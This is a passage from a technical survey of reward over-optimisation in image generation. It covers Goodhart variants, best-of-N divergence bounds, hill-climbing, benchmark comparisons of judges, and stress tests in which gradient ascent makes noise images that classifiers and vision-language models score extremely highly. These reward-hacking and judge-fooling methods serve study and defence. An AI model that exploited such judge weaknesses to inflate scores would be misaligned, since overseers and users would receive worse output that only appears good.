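- Regressional: the score differs from quality by some error, and selection picks up the error along with the quality.
- Extremal: the score tracks quality over the usual range but not at the extremes. Richer colour may improve most pictures until the colours turn garish.
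- Causal: the score and quality go together without one producing the other. If good photographers also tend to own sharp lenses, sharpening a badly composed picture raises its score and leaves the composition as it was.
- Adversarial: somebody deliberately games the measure. A program that searches over noise has no such intention, though a person who knows the judge's weaknesses might.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional variant the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount, which in the bell-curve model means halving the score. The halved score is a fair estimate of the winner's quality, but halving every score leaves the pictures in the same order, so the same one wins.

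### A bias that grows with the score

A simple example of the extremal variant can make quality fall. Let x measure some feature of the picture, such as the strength of its colours. The judge's score is x, while

quality = x − x²/4

Quality rises to 1 at x = 2, then falls to 0 at x = 4 and −3 at x = 6, while the score increases throughout.

Testing this judge on ordinary pictures would hardly reveal the problem. If x follows a standard bell curve over the generator's output, the correlation between score and quality is 0.94, against 0.71 for the judge with random errors. Yet the biased judge is the one that makes long searches harmful. With random search, its expected quality rises from 0.91 at 16 pictures to a peak of about 0.94 at 32, then falls to 0.79 at 256 and 0.3 at 4,096.

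### Errors with heavy tails

Quality gains can also vanish when the judge has no systematic bias but occasionally makes enormous errors. If quality and error both follow standard bell curves, a picture's score of 10 most likely combines 5 from each. If quality still follows a bell curve but the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, an error above 10 happens once in 1,000 pictures, while quality and error both exceed 5 about twice in a billion. Nearly every picture with a very high score is then an ordinary picture with a large scoring error.

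*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this in general. It assumes that quality and error are independent and that only items scoring above a threshold are accepted. This resembles random search, since keeping the best of N roughly means accepting the top 1/N. If the error has a heavy tail, one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, the average quality of accepted items returns to that of unselected items as the threshold rises. This result also requires a mild regularity condition on the error. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without bound as the threshold rises.

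El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume that quality has a limit and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With an exponential error, quality rises to a plateau, after which more selection neither helps nor harms. They call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. With a power-law error, they find the strong form, in which quality rises and then drops back to its unselected average. In one example this happened even though the error's standard deviation was only 1/256 of that of quality. As a rule of thumb for power-law errors, they warn against selecting less than the top 14% when the correlation between score and quality is 0.99, which corresponds to random search over about seven pictures. A correlation measured on ordinary pictures is thus a poor guide to how long a search can safely run, since the bell-curve judge had a correlation of only 0.71 and never did harm.

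To see whether real judges make heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two judges of text and found them mostly consistent with light tails. For images, CLIPScore has a fixed maximum, which strictly rules out a heavy tail. These facts offer limited reassurance, because the favourable theorem also requires the error to be independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the judge is accurate on very good and very bad items and noisy on those in the middle. The highest scores then all go to middling items, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the errors are most extreme for the worst items and selection drives quality down without limit.

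### Why random search stays near the generator

Random search can only choose among pictures the generator made, however bad the judge is. Suppose each candidate has probability p of being a certain type of image, such as a meaningless texture with an absurdly high score. The search can return that type only if at least one of the N candidates belongs to it, which has probability at most Np. If p is one in a million and N is 400, that probability is at most 1 in 2,500.

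This protects only against rare failures. If 5% of pictures have a fault that the judge rewards, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 96 candidates has it, and that candidate is likely to be selected.

The same reasoning shows that random search makes no picture more than N times as likely as it was before. If the generator's possible pictures are ranked by score, with u running from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, an ordinary picture is equally likely to have any u, so its probability density is 1 everywhere. The best of N falls below a given u only if all N candidates do, which has probability u^N. The density for the best of N is therefore N × u^(N−1), which never exceeds N.

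The usual measure of such a shift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Here it is the average, over the pictures the search returns, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the search made them. For the density above, log u averages −1/N, so

divergence = log N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N

With natural logarithms, this comes to 1.8 for 16 pictures, 4.5 for 256 and only 10 for 60,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula is an upper limit rather than an exact value when the same output can turn up repeatedly. For example, a generator with two equally likely outputs can diverge by at most log 2, or 0.69, whatever N is. They note that later work extended the limit to continuous outputs such as those of diffusion models.

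A small divergence also limits the benefit. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that if quality follows a bell curve, no method with divergence K can raise average quality by more than √(2K) standard deviations. For random search over 256 pictures, this limit is 3.02 standard deviations, and a search with a perfect judge achieves 2.83. In language-model experiments, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that random search came close to the best possible gain for its divergence, while two common reinforcement-learning methods fell well short.

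Rare pictures cause trouble even when they are the ones people want. A judge's average error over ordinary pictures says little about its error on the best 1%. A root-mean-square error of 0.05 overall is compatible with an error of 0.5 on that 1%, if the judge is perfect on the rest, because 0.5² × 0.01 = 0.05². Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a lower limit on the shortfall from the desired outputs:

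shortfall ≥ ¼ × √(C × mean squared error)

C measures how rarely the generator makes the desired outputs. If these are the top 1%, C is 100 and the worst-case shortfall is at least 0.125. This limit applies to every method that can only sample and score, but not every combination of judge and true quality produces a shortfall this large.

### Why hill-climbing and gradient ascent can go further

Each round of a hill-climb starts from the previous winner, so the shifts compound. With four neighbours per round, and steps that keep the noise at the right length, each round can make a picture up to four times as likely. After 24 rounds the cap is 4^24, about 280 trillion, compared with 96 for a random search over 96 pictures. The hill-climb still has a formal limit, but after a few dozen rounds it is far too loose to rule anything out.

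The biased judge shows what this can do. Let x be the component of the initial noise along one fixed direction, so that it follows a standard bell curve, and let the hill-climb take length-preserving steps of 0.1. The best of four random steps then averages 1.03 standard deviations uphill, and on average

new x = 0.995 × old x + 0.103

The table gives the expected results, again with quality equal to x − x²/4.

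| Pictures | Random search: score | Random search: quality | Hill-climb: score | Hill-climb: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.75 |
| 400 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 8.1 | −8.5 |
| 4,000 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 20.4 | −84 |

At 96 pictures, the hill-climb and random search differ little. At 400, the hill-climb has reached a score that random search would need far more than a trillion pictures to find, but the picture is ruined. The hill-climb levels off near 20.5, where shrinking the old noise cancels the average uphill step.

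Probability doesn't limit how far gradient ascent can raise x, because its steps don't depend on chance. In this example, it could rotate the whole noise vector of 65,536 numbers to point in the fixed direction. The noise would keep its typical length of 256, and x would also reach 256.

Real judges don't respond to a single direction in the noise, and their scores don't rise in a straight line, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism but can't be used to predict how a particular system will behave. The noise also has to pass through the generator, so even strange noise can only produce pictures the generator can make.

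### Over-optimisation curves

The best-known measurements of quality rising and then falling under optimisation come from language models. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements Gao and colleagues needed, so they used a judge with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" judge labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs. They then optimised answers against a smaller judge and measured quality with the gold judge. As optimisation continued, the gold score first rose and then fell.

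With d as the square root of the divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score:

random search: quality = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: quality = d × (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the small judge. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000. They attribute part of the gap between score and quality to random error, which lowers α. They attribute the eventual fall in quality mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, which β captures. Larger judges had a smaller β. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

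When α = 1 and β = 1/4, the random-search formula is the same parabola as the biased judge's. Quality then peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4, which takes about 150 candidates. The whole gain disappears at d = 4, a divergence of 16, which takes about 24 million candidates. Random search can therefore over-optimise, but losing the whole gain may take more computing than anyone would spend on one answer or picture.

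Reinforcement learning produced far more divergence for the same gain, because every training step starts from the result of the last. Divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, while for random search it grows with log N. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted quality against the small judge's score, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher quality. Divergence is therefore a poor way to compare different methods, and a stopping point from random search doesn't carry over to a hill-climb. The experiment also can't detect errors that the gold judge makes about what people want.

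*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits training methods with no separate judge, but a parabola in d fits about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. Aouad and colleagues added the amount of training data. In their model, quality gains grow with the square root of either the divergence or log M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge. Training data limits the gains because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M answers can be only so much better than average. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, closely matched the model. For random search, where divergence is about log N, the model suggests that the useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to the training data.

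Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive a formula for the quality gain when a penalty of strength λ holds the optimised model near the original:

quality gain = covariance of quality with e^(score/λ) / average of e^(score/λ)

Both the covariance and the average are calculated over ordinary outputs, so a developer with quality ratings for a sample of them could estimate the gain before optimising anything. A weaker penalty gives more weight to the highest scores, where the judge's errors matter most. The same team proves that averaging n judges shrinks the gap between the result and the ideal at a rate of 1/√n, under assumptions that let the judges' errors cancel, but averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share.

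Theorists disagree about how much a rise and fall in quality counts against random search. Huang and colleagues prove that random search loses quality once N passes a critical value, and propose a variant that rejects some high-scoring candidates to prevent this. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, random search became less accurate at large N and their variant did not. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall on GSM8K and offers a different remedy. But Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to measuring quality in points when people only say which of two outputs they prefer. They prove that random search with a well-chosen N is as good as any method if the aim is to win such comparisons and the judge seldom disagrees with people about typical pairs, though too large an N still does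 harm. Their measure suits image judges, since most of these learn from comparisons, but choosing N well requires some evidence of what people prefer.

### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Two papers contain theorems titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but neither theorem proves that quality must fall. In the theorem by Khalaf and colleagues, true quality changes direction at most once as a search intensifies. Steady improvement is one of the four possibilities they list.

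Even the single turn isn't guaranteed. Suppose pictures are good if their score ranks between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. The chance that random search returns a good picture is then

0.9^N − 0.5^N + 1 − 0.999^N

This rises to 61% at N = 3, falls to 5% at N = 50 and climbs to 99% at N = 5,000. For random search, the theorem does hold if quality changes direction at most once as the score increases. A drop in quality is a good reason to stop a search, but it doesn't prove that quality would never recover.

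Jena and colleagues argue that reward hacking in image generators comes from the goal of maximising the expected score, rather than from flaws in the judge. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so a generator gets the highest average score for a prompt by producing the top-scoring picture every time. Others had tried randomly disabling parts of the judge during training, but this doesn't help, because the average over all the partly disabled versions is another score to maximise.

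The mathematics is right, but it rests on strong assumptions. Training must be able to produce any distribution of images and must reach the exact optimum. The score must be the only thing being optimised, so adding a penalty for moving away from the original generator changes the result. The top score must also belong to one picture or a few isolated ones. If the judge only checks whether the requested objects are present, many different pictures can get the top score, and a generator could maximise it without losing variety.

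More importantly, the argument doesn't depend on any difference between score and quality. It would apply equally to a perfect judge, and the generator would then produce the best possible picture over and over. Jena and colleagues call this loss of variety reward hacking. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) uses the term for rising scores on images that people judge to be worse. Hong and colleagues describe that kind of failure in trained generators, where unrealistic images full of artifacts get high scores. The lemma doesn't show that maximising a score has to make images worse in this way.

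The argument also matters little for a search whose purpose is to return the single best picture. Random search over N pictures can't reach the collapsed state anyway, since it makes no picture more than N times as likely as the generator did. The argument matters most for training, because a generator that has lost its variety can't serve people who want 20 different pictures of the same thing.

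## Benchmark experiments that search with one judge and score with others

A search almost always raises the score it optimises, because it keeps the highest-scoring pictures. To find out whether the pictures improved too, researchers let one judge guide the search and then score the winners with held-out judges that the search didn't use. If the held-out scores also rise, the pictures probably did improve. If they stay flat, the gain may be specific to the judge that guided the search. If they fall, the pictures have probably lost something else that people want.

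### ImageNet: better examples, less variety

Ma and colleagues began with SiT-XL, a generator that makes small pictures from one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels instead of a prompt. They measured sets of 50,000 pictures in two ways. The Inception Score is high when a standard classifier is confident about each picture and the whole set covers many classes. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the features that the classifier computes for generated and real pictures:

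FID = ‖m − m′‖² + trace(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½)

Here m and C are the mean and covariance of the generated pictures' features, and m′ and C′ are those of real pictures' features. A lower FID is better. A set of near-identical pictures has too little covariance, so its FID is poor no matter how good each picture is.

When random search optimised either measure directly, that measure improved a great deal. This shows that a search can find better noises, but it doesn't test for overfitting, because the judge and the final measure were the same.

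The more realistic test used classifiers built on CLIP and on DINO, another image network, as judges. For each label, random search kept the picture that the classifier matched most strongly to that label. As the number of candidates grew, the Inception Score kept rising, but beyond a certain point FID got worse. Precision, the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, rose, while recall, the share of real variety that the generated pictures cover, fell. The pictures became better examples of their classes but more alike. The Inception Score doesn't measure this loss of variety, since a generator could get a top score by repeating one perfect picture per class.

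Zero-order search and search over paths, the two local methods, reduced the loss of variety somewhat, and the Inception Score still rose.

Some judges also worked on ImageNet but did poorly elsewhere. One, which needed no label, compared the features of a late preview with those of the finished picture and favoured noises for which the two were similar. It guided the search well on ImageNet, but with FLUX.1-dev and text prompts, using it to search 16 candidates raised ImageReward only from 0.97 to between 1.02 and 1.04.

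### DrawBench: what one judge's gain costs another

For text prompts, Ma and colleagues used DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts in 11 categories that test skills such as counting and placing objects. FLUX.1-dev made one final picture per prompt. The table shows results for random search over 96 candidates. The last column gives the grade out of 100 from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which never guided a search. The ensemble combines the other three judges.

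| Judge used in the search | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Searching on either the aesthetic score or CLIPScore lowered the other. Ma and colleagues suggest that the aesthetic predictor favours highly stylised pictures that stray from the prompt, while CLIPScore favours a literal match over looks. Both drops were modest. Aesthetic search lowered CLIPScore by 0.02, about a fifth of the 0.11 gained by searching on CLIPScore directly. The drop in aesthetic score from CLIPScore search was also about a fifth of the gain from searching on the aesthetic score directly.

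The Gemini grade rose in every case, even when one of the other scores fell. So these searches overfit somewhat but showed no sign of over-optimisation at 96 candidates. Searching on ImageReward had no visible side effects, which makes sense because its training data covered both fit to the prompt and general quality.

Using the ensemble to choose among 64 candidates improved some parts of the grade more than others. Originality rose from 67.6 to 75.4, emotional resonance from 74.0 to 79.3, and accuracy to the prompt from 89.4 to 93.8. Visual quality rose only from 93.0 to 93.6, and internal consistency stayed at 97.0. FLUX.1-dev already scored highly on both, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether search can repair badly drawn pictures.

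### T2I-CompBench: did the picture contain what the prompt asked for?

T2I-CompBench tests content rather than beauty. Ma and colleagues used its 1,800 validation prompts, made two pictures for each and searched 64 candidates per picture. The benchmark's own graders include BLIP-VQA, a model that answers questions about images, for colour, shape and texture, and UniDet, an object detector, for positions and counts. Complex prompts get a weighted mixture of scores that also includes CLIPScore.

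| Judge used in the search | Colour | Shape | Texture | Position | Number | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.769 | 0.519 | 0.629 | 0.243 | 0.617 | 0.360 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 0.762 | 0.512 | 0.583 | 0.259 | 0.616 | 0.347 |
| CLIPScore | 0.801 | 0.572 | 0.701 | 0.299 | 0.646 | 0.370 |
| ImageReward | 0.830 | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.315 | 0.679 | 0.381 |
| Ensemble | 0.820 | 0.596 | 0.720 | 0.304 | 0.662 | 0.375 |

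Aesthetic search lowered five of the six scores, and texture fell most. The aesthetic predictor scores an image without seeing the prompt, so it can't penalize a metal chair when the prompt asked for a wooden one. For someone who needs the right objects in the right materials, this search was worse than no search, although searching with the same predictor had raised the Gemini grade on DrawBench.

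ImageReward came first in every column. Part of its lead may come from sharing a base model, BLIP, with the grader for colour, shape and texture. But it also led on position and number, which UniDet graded, so the shared base model can't explain the whole result.

### Combining judges

Each judge in the ensemble ranks all the candidates, and the program keeps the one with the best average rank. A picture that ranks 1st, 60th and 50th averages 37, so it loses to one that ranks 10th, 8th and 12th and averages 10. The ensemble uses ranks because aesthetic scores run to about 7 while CLIPScore stays below 1, so the aesthetic score would dominate a sum of the raw scores.

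Ranks also limit the effect of extreme scoring errors. If one of three judges gives a meaningless texture a very high score, the texture only gets first place from that judge, and poor ranks from the other two can still keep it from winning. However, ranks ignore margins, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one. They also depend on which other candidates are present. In a hill-climb that ranks just two neighbours with three judges, picking the best average rank is the same as taking a majority vote.

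The bell-curve model of random errors, in which quality and each judge's error vary equally, shows how much an ensemble could help. The picture that one judge scores highest out of 96 has an average quality of 1.8, compared with 2.5 for a perfect judge. Averaging the scores of three judges with independent errors raises the 1.8 to 2.2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average quality is only 1.9, and if all three judges make the same errors, the extra judges add nothing. The aesthetic predictor and CLIPScore both build on CLIP, so their errors are probably not fully independent.

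On DrawBench, the ensemble achieved 46% of the aesthetic gain from a dedicated search, 55% of the CLIPScore gain and 72% of the ImageReward gain. It also had the highest Gemini grade, 1.1 points above ImageReward alone. But on T2I-CompBench it trailed ImageReward in all six columns. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the aesthetic predictor, whose score was irrelevant or harmful there. The aesthetic score was useful on DrawBench because Gemini's grade covers originality and emotional effect as well as accuracy. An ensemble is a good default when the user wants improvement on several measures, but including a judge that ignores part of the task can make the ensemble worse than its best member.

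Another remedy is to use separate judges for steering generation and choosing among the results. Zhang and colleagues took a generator that wasn't conditioned on class and steered it towards a class with the derivative of a classifier's score. Derivatives are good at finding patterns that fool a classifier, and if the same classifier then chooses among the results, it is fooled again. They therefore steered with one classifier, chose with a second and measured accuracy with a third. With eight candidates, accuracy was 35.8% when one classifier did both steering and choosing, and 49.2% when two classifiers split the jobs. Two classifiers with only four candidates reached 37.5%, still better than one classifier with eight. FID also improved, from 155.7 to 127.8 at eight candidates. The test covered only two labels, and the method depends on the two classifiers having different weaknesses, but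 the gain was large and the method takes little extra computation.

### Does local search overfit less than random search?

Ma and colleagues argue that random search overfits quickly because it searches the entire noise space, whereas local search changes a candidate only slightly each time. Their results support this for variety on ImageNet, but not for the quality of single pictures on DrawBench.

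The table compares the three methods on DrawBench with the same budget. The first number in each cell is the rise in the score that guided the search, and the second is the rise in the Gemini grade.

| Judge used in the search | Random search | Zero-order search | Search over paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | +0.59, +1.75 | +0.54, +1.61 | +0.52, +1.57 |
| CLIPScore | +0.11, +1.86 | +0.10, +1.19 | +0.10, +1.16 |
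| ImageReward | +0.61, +2.80 | +0.53, +1.93 | +0.52, +2.04 |

Ma and colleagues attribute random search's higher scores to its faster convergence on the judges' biases. But random search also got the highest grade in every row from Gemini, which played no part in the search, and with the ensemble it led by 0.9 points. If convergence on the judges' biases were the main reason for the higher scores, random search's lead should shrink or vanish under an independent grader.

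A method that optimises less will usually overfit less, so a fairer comparison is how much the grade improved per point gained in the guiding score. With the aesthetic predictor, all three methods gained about 3 points of grade per point of score. With ImageReward, random search gained 4.6, zero-order search 3.6 and search over paths 3.9. Random search also did better with CLIPScore. The only result favouring local search is that searching on CLIPScore lowered the aesthetic score by 0.07 to 0.08 with the local methods, compared with 0.11 with random search. These are averages over 200 prompts without error bars, so the small gaps may be due to chance.

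There is also little theoretical reason to expect local search to be safer than random search for a single picture. Its steps compound from round to round, so it is safe only while the steps are few and small, and a long enough run can go much further than random search.

Short local searches can produce more varied images than random searches. Suppose we want 50 pictures of a goldfish, and the judge is a classifier that gives its top scores to close-up side views. Each of 50 random searches draws from the full range of pictures, so most will find a close-up side view and keep it. Each short local search stays near its own starting noise, so 50 different starts tend to give 50 different layouts. This works only while the steps are small. On ImageNet, zero-order search lost its variety when the steps were large.

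Schweiger and colleagues found the same pattern outside images, when they searched for protein structures that a real chain of amino acids could fold into. For chains of 50 amino acids, zero-order search scored 0.59 on this measure, against 0.53 for random search. Its designs were also more varied, with 0.39 distinct clusters per usable design against 0.27. The ordering was the same for chains of 100. The reduced version of CMA-ES scored higher than both but had the least variety, perhaps because all its runs started from an array of zeros. That would fit the goldfish example, where variety comes from the different starting points.

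Local search should therefore overfit less when the user wants a varied set of images, starts each run from fresh noise and stops early. There is no good reason to expect less overfitting when the user wants a single image from a long run.

### Results from newer search methods

More advanced methods have since scored higher than those Ma and colleagues tested, but much of the evidence comes from the same judge that guided the search.

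Ye and colleagues compared methods on four generators at 200 pictures per prompt. In their main comparison, each score comes from a separate search that optimised that same score. On FLUX.1-dev, ImageReward rose from 1.02 without search to 1.67 with random search and 1.79 with Spectral Evolution Search. Random search therefore achieved 84% of the gain from Spectral Evolution Search on FLUX.1-dev, and it achieved 95% on Stable Diffusion XL. Search also raised scores substantially on Qwen-Image, a newer generator released in 2025, where ImageReward rose from 0.92 to 1.56 with zero-order search and 1.79 with Spectral Evolution Search.

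Their longest runs are harder to interpret. With the aesthetic predictor as judge, random search's score levelled off after about 200 pictures, while Spectral Evolution Search's score was still rising at 1,000. This could mean that the pictures kept improving, but over-optimisation would also raise the guiding judge's score. Ye and colleagues argue that freezing the fine part of the noise keeps the search away from subtle textures that earn undeserved high scores. This is plausible for texture, but the coarse part of the noise controls layout, so a judge that doesn't take the prompt into account could still give a high score to a beautiful picture of the wrong scene.

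Schweiger and colleagues likewise scored their image searches with the same judge that guided them. They also show winning images that scored highly on ImageReward or HPSv2 (Human Preference Score, version 2) but missed the prompt's central idea or misplaced objects. These examples show that the problem occurs, but not how often.

In an extreme case, Jajal and colleagues replaced the trained judge with the size of the compressed image file and searched for the smallest. The best pictures averaged 66.9 kB with random search and 18.3 kB with an evolution strategy called PGPE. Many of the PGPE pictures were plain or single-coloured and left out what the prompt asked for. Every picture still came from the generator, so searching only over noise isn't enough to keep a picture on topic.

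Their results with ordinary judges show that comparing only the top scores understates the benefit of directed search. Each method ran for 15 rounds of 16 pictures on DrawBench. The best picture averaged 1.41 on ImageReward with random search and 1.46 with zero-order search. But the median picture in the best round scored 0.38 with random search, 0.97 with zero-order search and 1.38 with the genetic algorithm. Directed search is therefore much better for someone who wants a whole batch of high-scoring pictures and doesn't need them to differ much.

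The genetic algorithm's advantage over random search also depended on the generator. On another set of prompts, the advantage was 0.20 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.10 on Stable Diffusion 3 and only 0.02 on a fast version of PixArt-α. ImageReward scores rarely exceed 2, so a good generator leaves less room for improvement. This can't fully explain the differences, because PixArt-α had more room for improvement than Stable Diffusion 3, as its random search score was lower. Jajal and colleagues suspect that some generators' noise is harder to search.

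### What held-out judges can miss

A held-out judge gives an honest estimate only if its errors are unrelated to those of the guiding judge. Suppose that

guiding score = quality + shared error + own error

held-out score = quality + shared error + a different own error

and that all these parts are independent with the same variance. If the search raises the guiding score by 3 points, 1 point on average comes from quality, 1 from the shared error and 1 from the guiding judge's own error. The held-out score rises by 2 points, twice the real improvement. Without the shared error, it would rise by exactly as much as quality does.

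Judges can share errors because they use the same network, as those built on CLIP do, or because they were trained on the same data. Ma and colleagues searched with a version of Stable Diffusion XL that others had already trained on human choices from Pick-a-Pic. That training had raised PickScore from 22.39 to 22.54, and a search over 32 candidates raised it to 23.54. But PickScore was also trained on Pick-a-Pic, and it was part of the ensemble guiding the search. The result therefore shows that search can still raise scores after preference training, but not that people would like the pictures more.

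A fall in a held-out score is often more informative than a rise, because errors that the two judges share tend to raise both scores. But a fall can also reflect a flaw in the held-out judge. When searching with CLIPScore lowers the aesthetic score, the images may have become uglier, or they may only have lost some of the stylisation that the aesthetic predictor overvalues.

Gemini has different origins from the other three judges, so its grade is the best check in these experiments, but Gemini is also a learned model. Ma and colleagues treat its grade as a stand-in for human preference because of Gemini's broad training and the range of qualities it graded. A rise of 3.9 points doesn't show how many people would notice the difference or prefer the new picture. If Gemini tends to overrate dramatic pictures, for instance, that could explain some of the rise in the grades for originality and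 emotional resonance.

Averages can also hide failures, because a search that slightly improves the images for 190 prompts and ruins them for 10 can still raise the mean score. A developer who cares about the worst results therefore has to look at individual images.

### Quality per unit of compute

Using more sampling steps is the simplest way to put more computing into a picture, but it stops helping after a few dozen steps. Trying more noises keeps helping for longer, with diminishing returns. With FLUX.1-dev and the ensemble, the Gemini grade rose from 84.29 without search to 85.17 with 4 candidates, 86.42 with 16 and 88.08 with 64. The first 4 candidates added about 0.22 points each, the next 12 about 0.10 each and the last 48 about 0.03 each.

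A search can also save compute by using fewer function evaluations for each candidate than for the final picture. On ImageNet, Ma and colleagues used 50 for each candidate and 250 for the final picture. With fewer than 50 per candidate, the search improved faster at first but ended up with worse pictures, and using more than 50 hardly helped.

Search can let a small generator compete with a large one. Ma and colleagues compared PixArt-Σ, which uses much less compute, with a single picture from FLUX.1-dev. The ensemble guided the search. In the compute column, 1 is the compute needed to generate one FLUX picture.

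| Generator | Compute | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, no search | 1 | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| PixArt-Σ | about 0.06 | 5.94 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 84.67 |
| PixArt-Σ | about 0.09 | 6.03 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 85.62 |
| PixArt-Σ | about 2.59 | 6.20 | 0.73 | 1.15 | 86.95 |

With search, PixArt-Σ matched FLUX on CLIPScore and ImageReward and beat it on the other two measures, using about a tenth of the compute. PixArt-Σ already led slightly on the Gemini grade without search, so search explains only part of this result. Search closed the gaps in CLIPScore and ImageReward, two of the judges that guided it.

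Ma and colleagues warn that the compute figures are approximate, and the figure of one tenth may be too low. Their breakdown of the grades gives 84.67 for PixArt-Σ with no search and 85.62 with 4 candidates. If one picture takes 0.06 units of compute, four take about 0.24, so a quarter may be closer. That would still be much less than FLUX needed to reach the same grade, since FLUX had to search over more than 4 candidates, using more than four times its own basic compute.

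The smaller model's advantage doesn't hold at every budget. With 64 candidates each, FLUX reached 88.08 and PixArt-Σ 87.55, so the larger model is the better choice when quality matters more than compute. A small model also has to be reasonably good without search. On ImageNet, the medium-sized SiT-L with search beat the larger SiT-XL at low budgets, but the smallest model, SiT-B, was too weak for search to close the gap.

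Schweiger and colleagues make a similar case for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with examples in which a search using 1,500 judge calls matched or beat an ordinary FLUX.1-dev picture. Trust-region search over 400 pictures also raised Stable Diffusion's ImageReward score from −0.16 to 1.62, compared with the 0.97 that Ma and colleagues measured for FLUX on the same prompts. But this comparison favours Stable Diffusion, because ImageReward guided its search and was not used to generate the FLUX pictures. The PixArt-Σ result is stronger evidence because it includes a score from a model that didn't guide the search.

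## Experiments that push the optimisation until the image breaks

Most benchmark searches stop after a few hundred pictures, all from a generator that seldom produces anything bizarre. Stress tests loosen these limits. Some researchers drop the generator and change pixels directly, while others keep it but follow the gradient of the judge's score until the generator produces pictures it would almost never make by chance.

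### Optimising pixels without a generator

Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune ran an early test of this kind in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015). They changed images to raise a classifier's confidence, using gradient ascent or an evolutionary algorithm. The results looked like static or abstract patterns, yet the classifier labelled many as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. The evolutionary algorithm used only the classifier's scores, so finding such images doesn't require gradients.

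Derivatives make the job much easier because an image contains so many numbers. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608. Suppose the score responds equally strongly to each number, and a program changes every one by the same tiny amount. If the program chooses at random whether to raise or lower each number, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically about 443 times the effect of a single change (443 is the square root of 196,608). If it uses the derivative to choose, all the effects add up, and the total is 196,608 times the effect of a single change. Goodfellow and colleagues gave this explanation in 2014, according to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), an unsigned guide to a more recent study.

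That study, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), optimised images against vision-language models. The Center, a nonprofit, wanted to measure which experiences such models prefer and made the images to explore the extremes. As Williams explains in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), the researchers gave a model two experiences, asked which one made it "more happy / less sad", and allowed only A or B as an answer. They then fitted a bell curve to each experience, with centre μ and width σ. In this type of model, a close relative of Bradley-Terry,

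P(a beats b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If both widths are 1, a lead of 2 means that a wins 92% of comparisons.

Williams objects that such tests don't adequately separate feelings from preferences or value judgements. An optimiser doesn't need the distinction, since it uses only the stated preference. Richard Ren, one of the researchers, describes the whole training signal in Gioino's *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (2026) as "what do you prefer, A or B". The procedure was gradient ascent on pixels:

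1. Fill a 256 by 256 image with random noise.
2. Measure how strongly the model prefers it in forced choices.
3. Work backwards through the model to find how each pixel value affects that preference.
4. Move all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, and return to step 2.

The guide gives 500 steps for this process, while Gioino writes of thousands of adjustments. With Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, the score began near −2, passed that of the best natural image in the comparison at about step 75, and stayed above it for the remaining 85% of the run, levelling off near +4.5.

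The finished images look like coloured static to people, but the models' descriptions of them mention kittens, baby pandas, smiling faces, gardens and a woman holding a laughing baby. The researchers had models rank the images among 644 short texts, and the optimised images ranked above 97% to 100% of the texts, including "cancer is cured". Images optimised in the opposite direction ranked below 99% of the texts.

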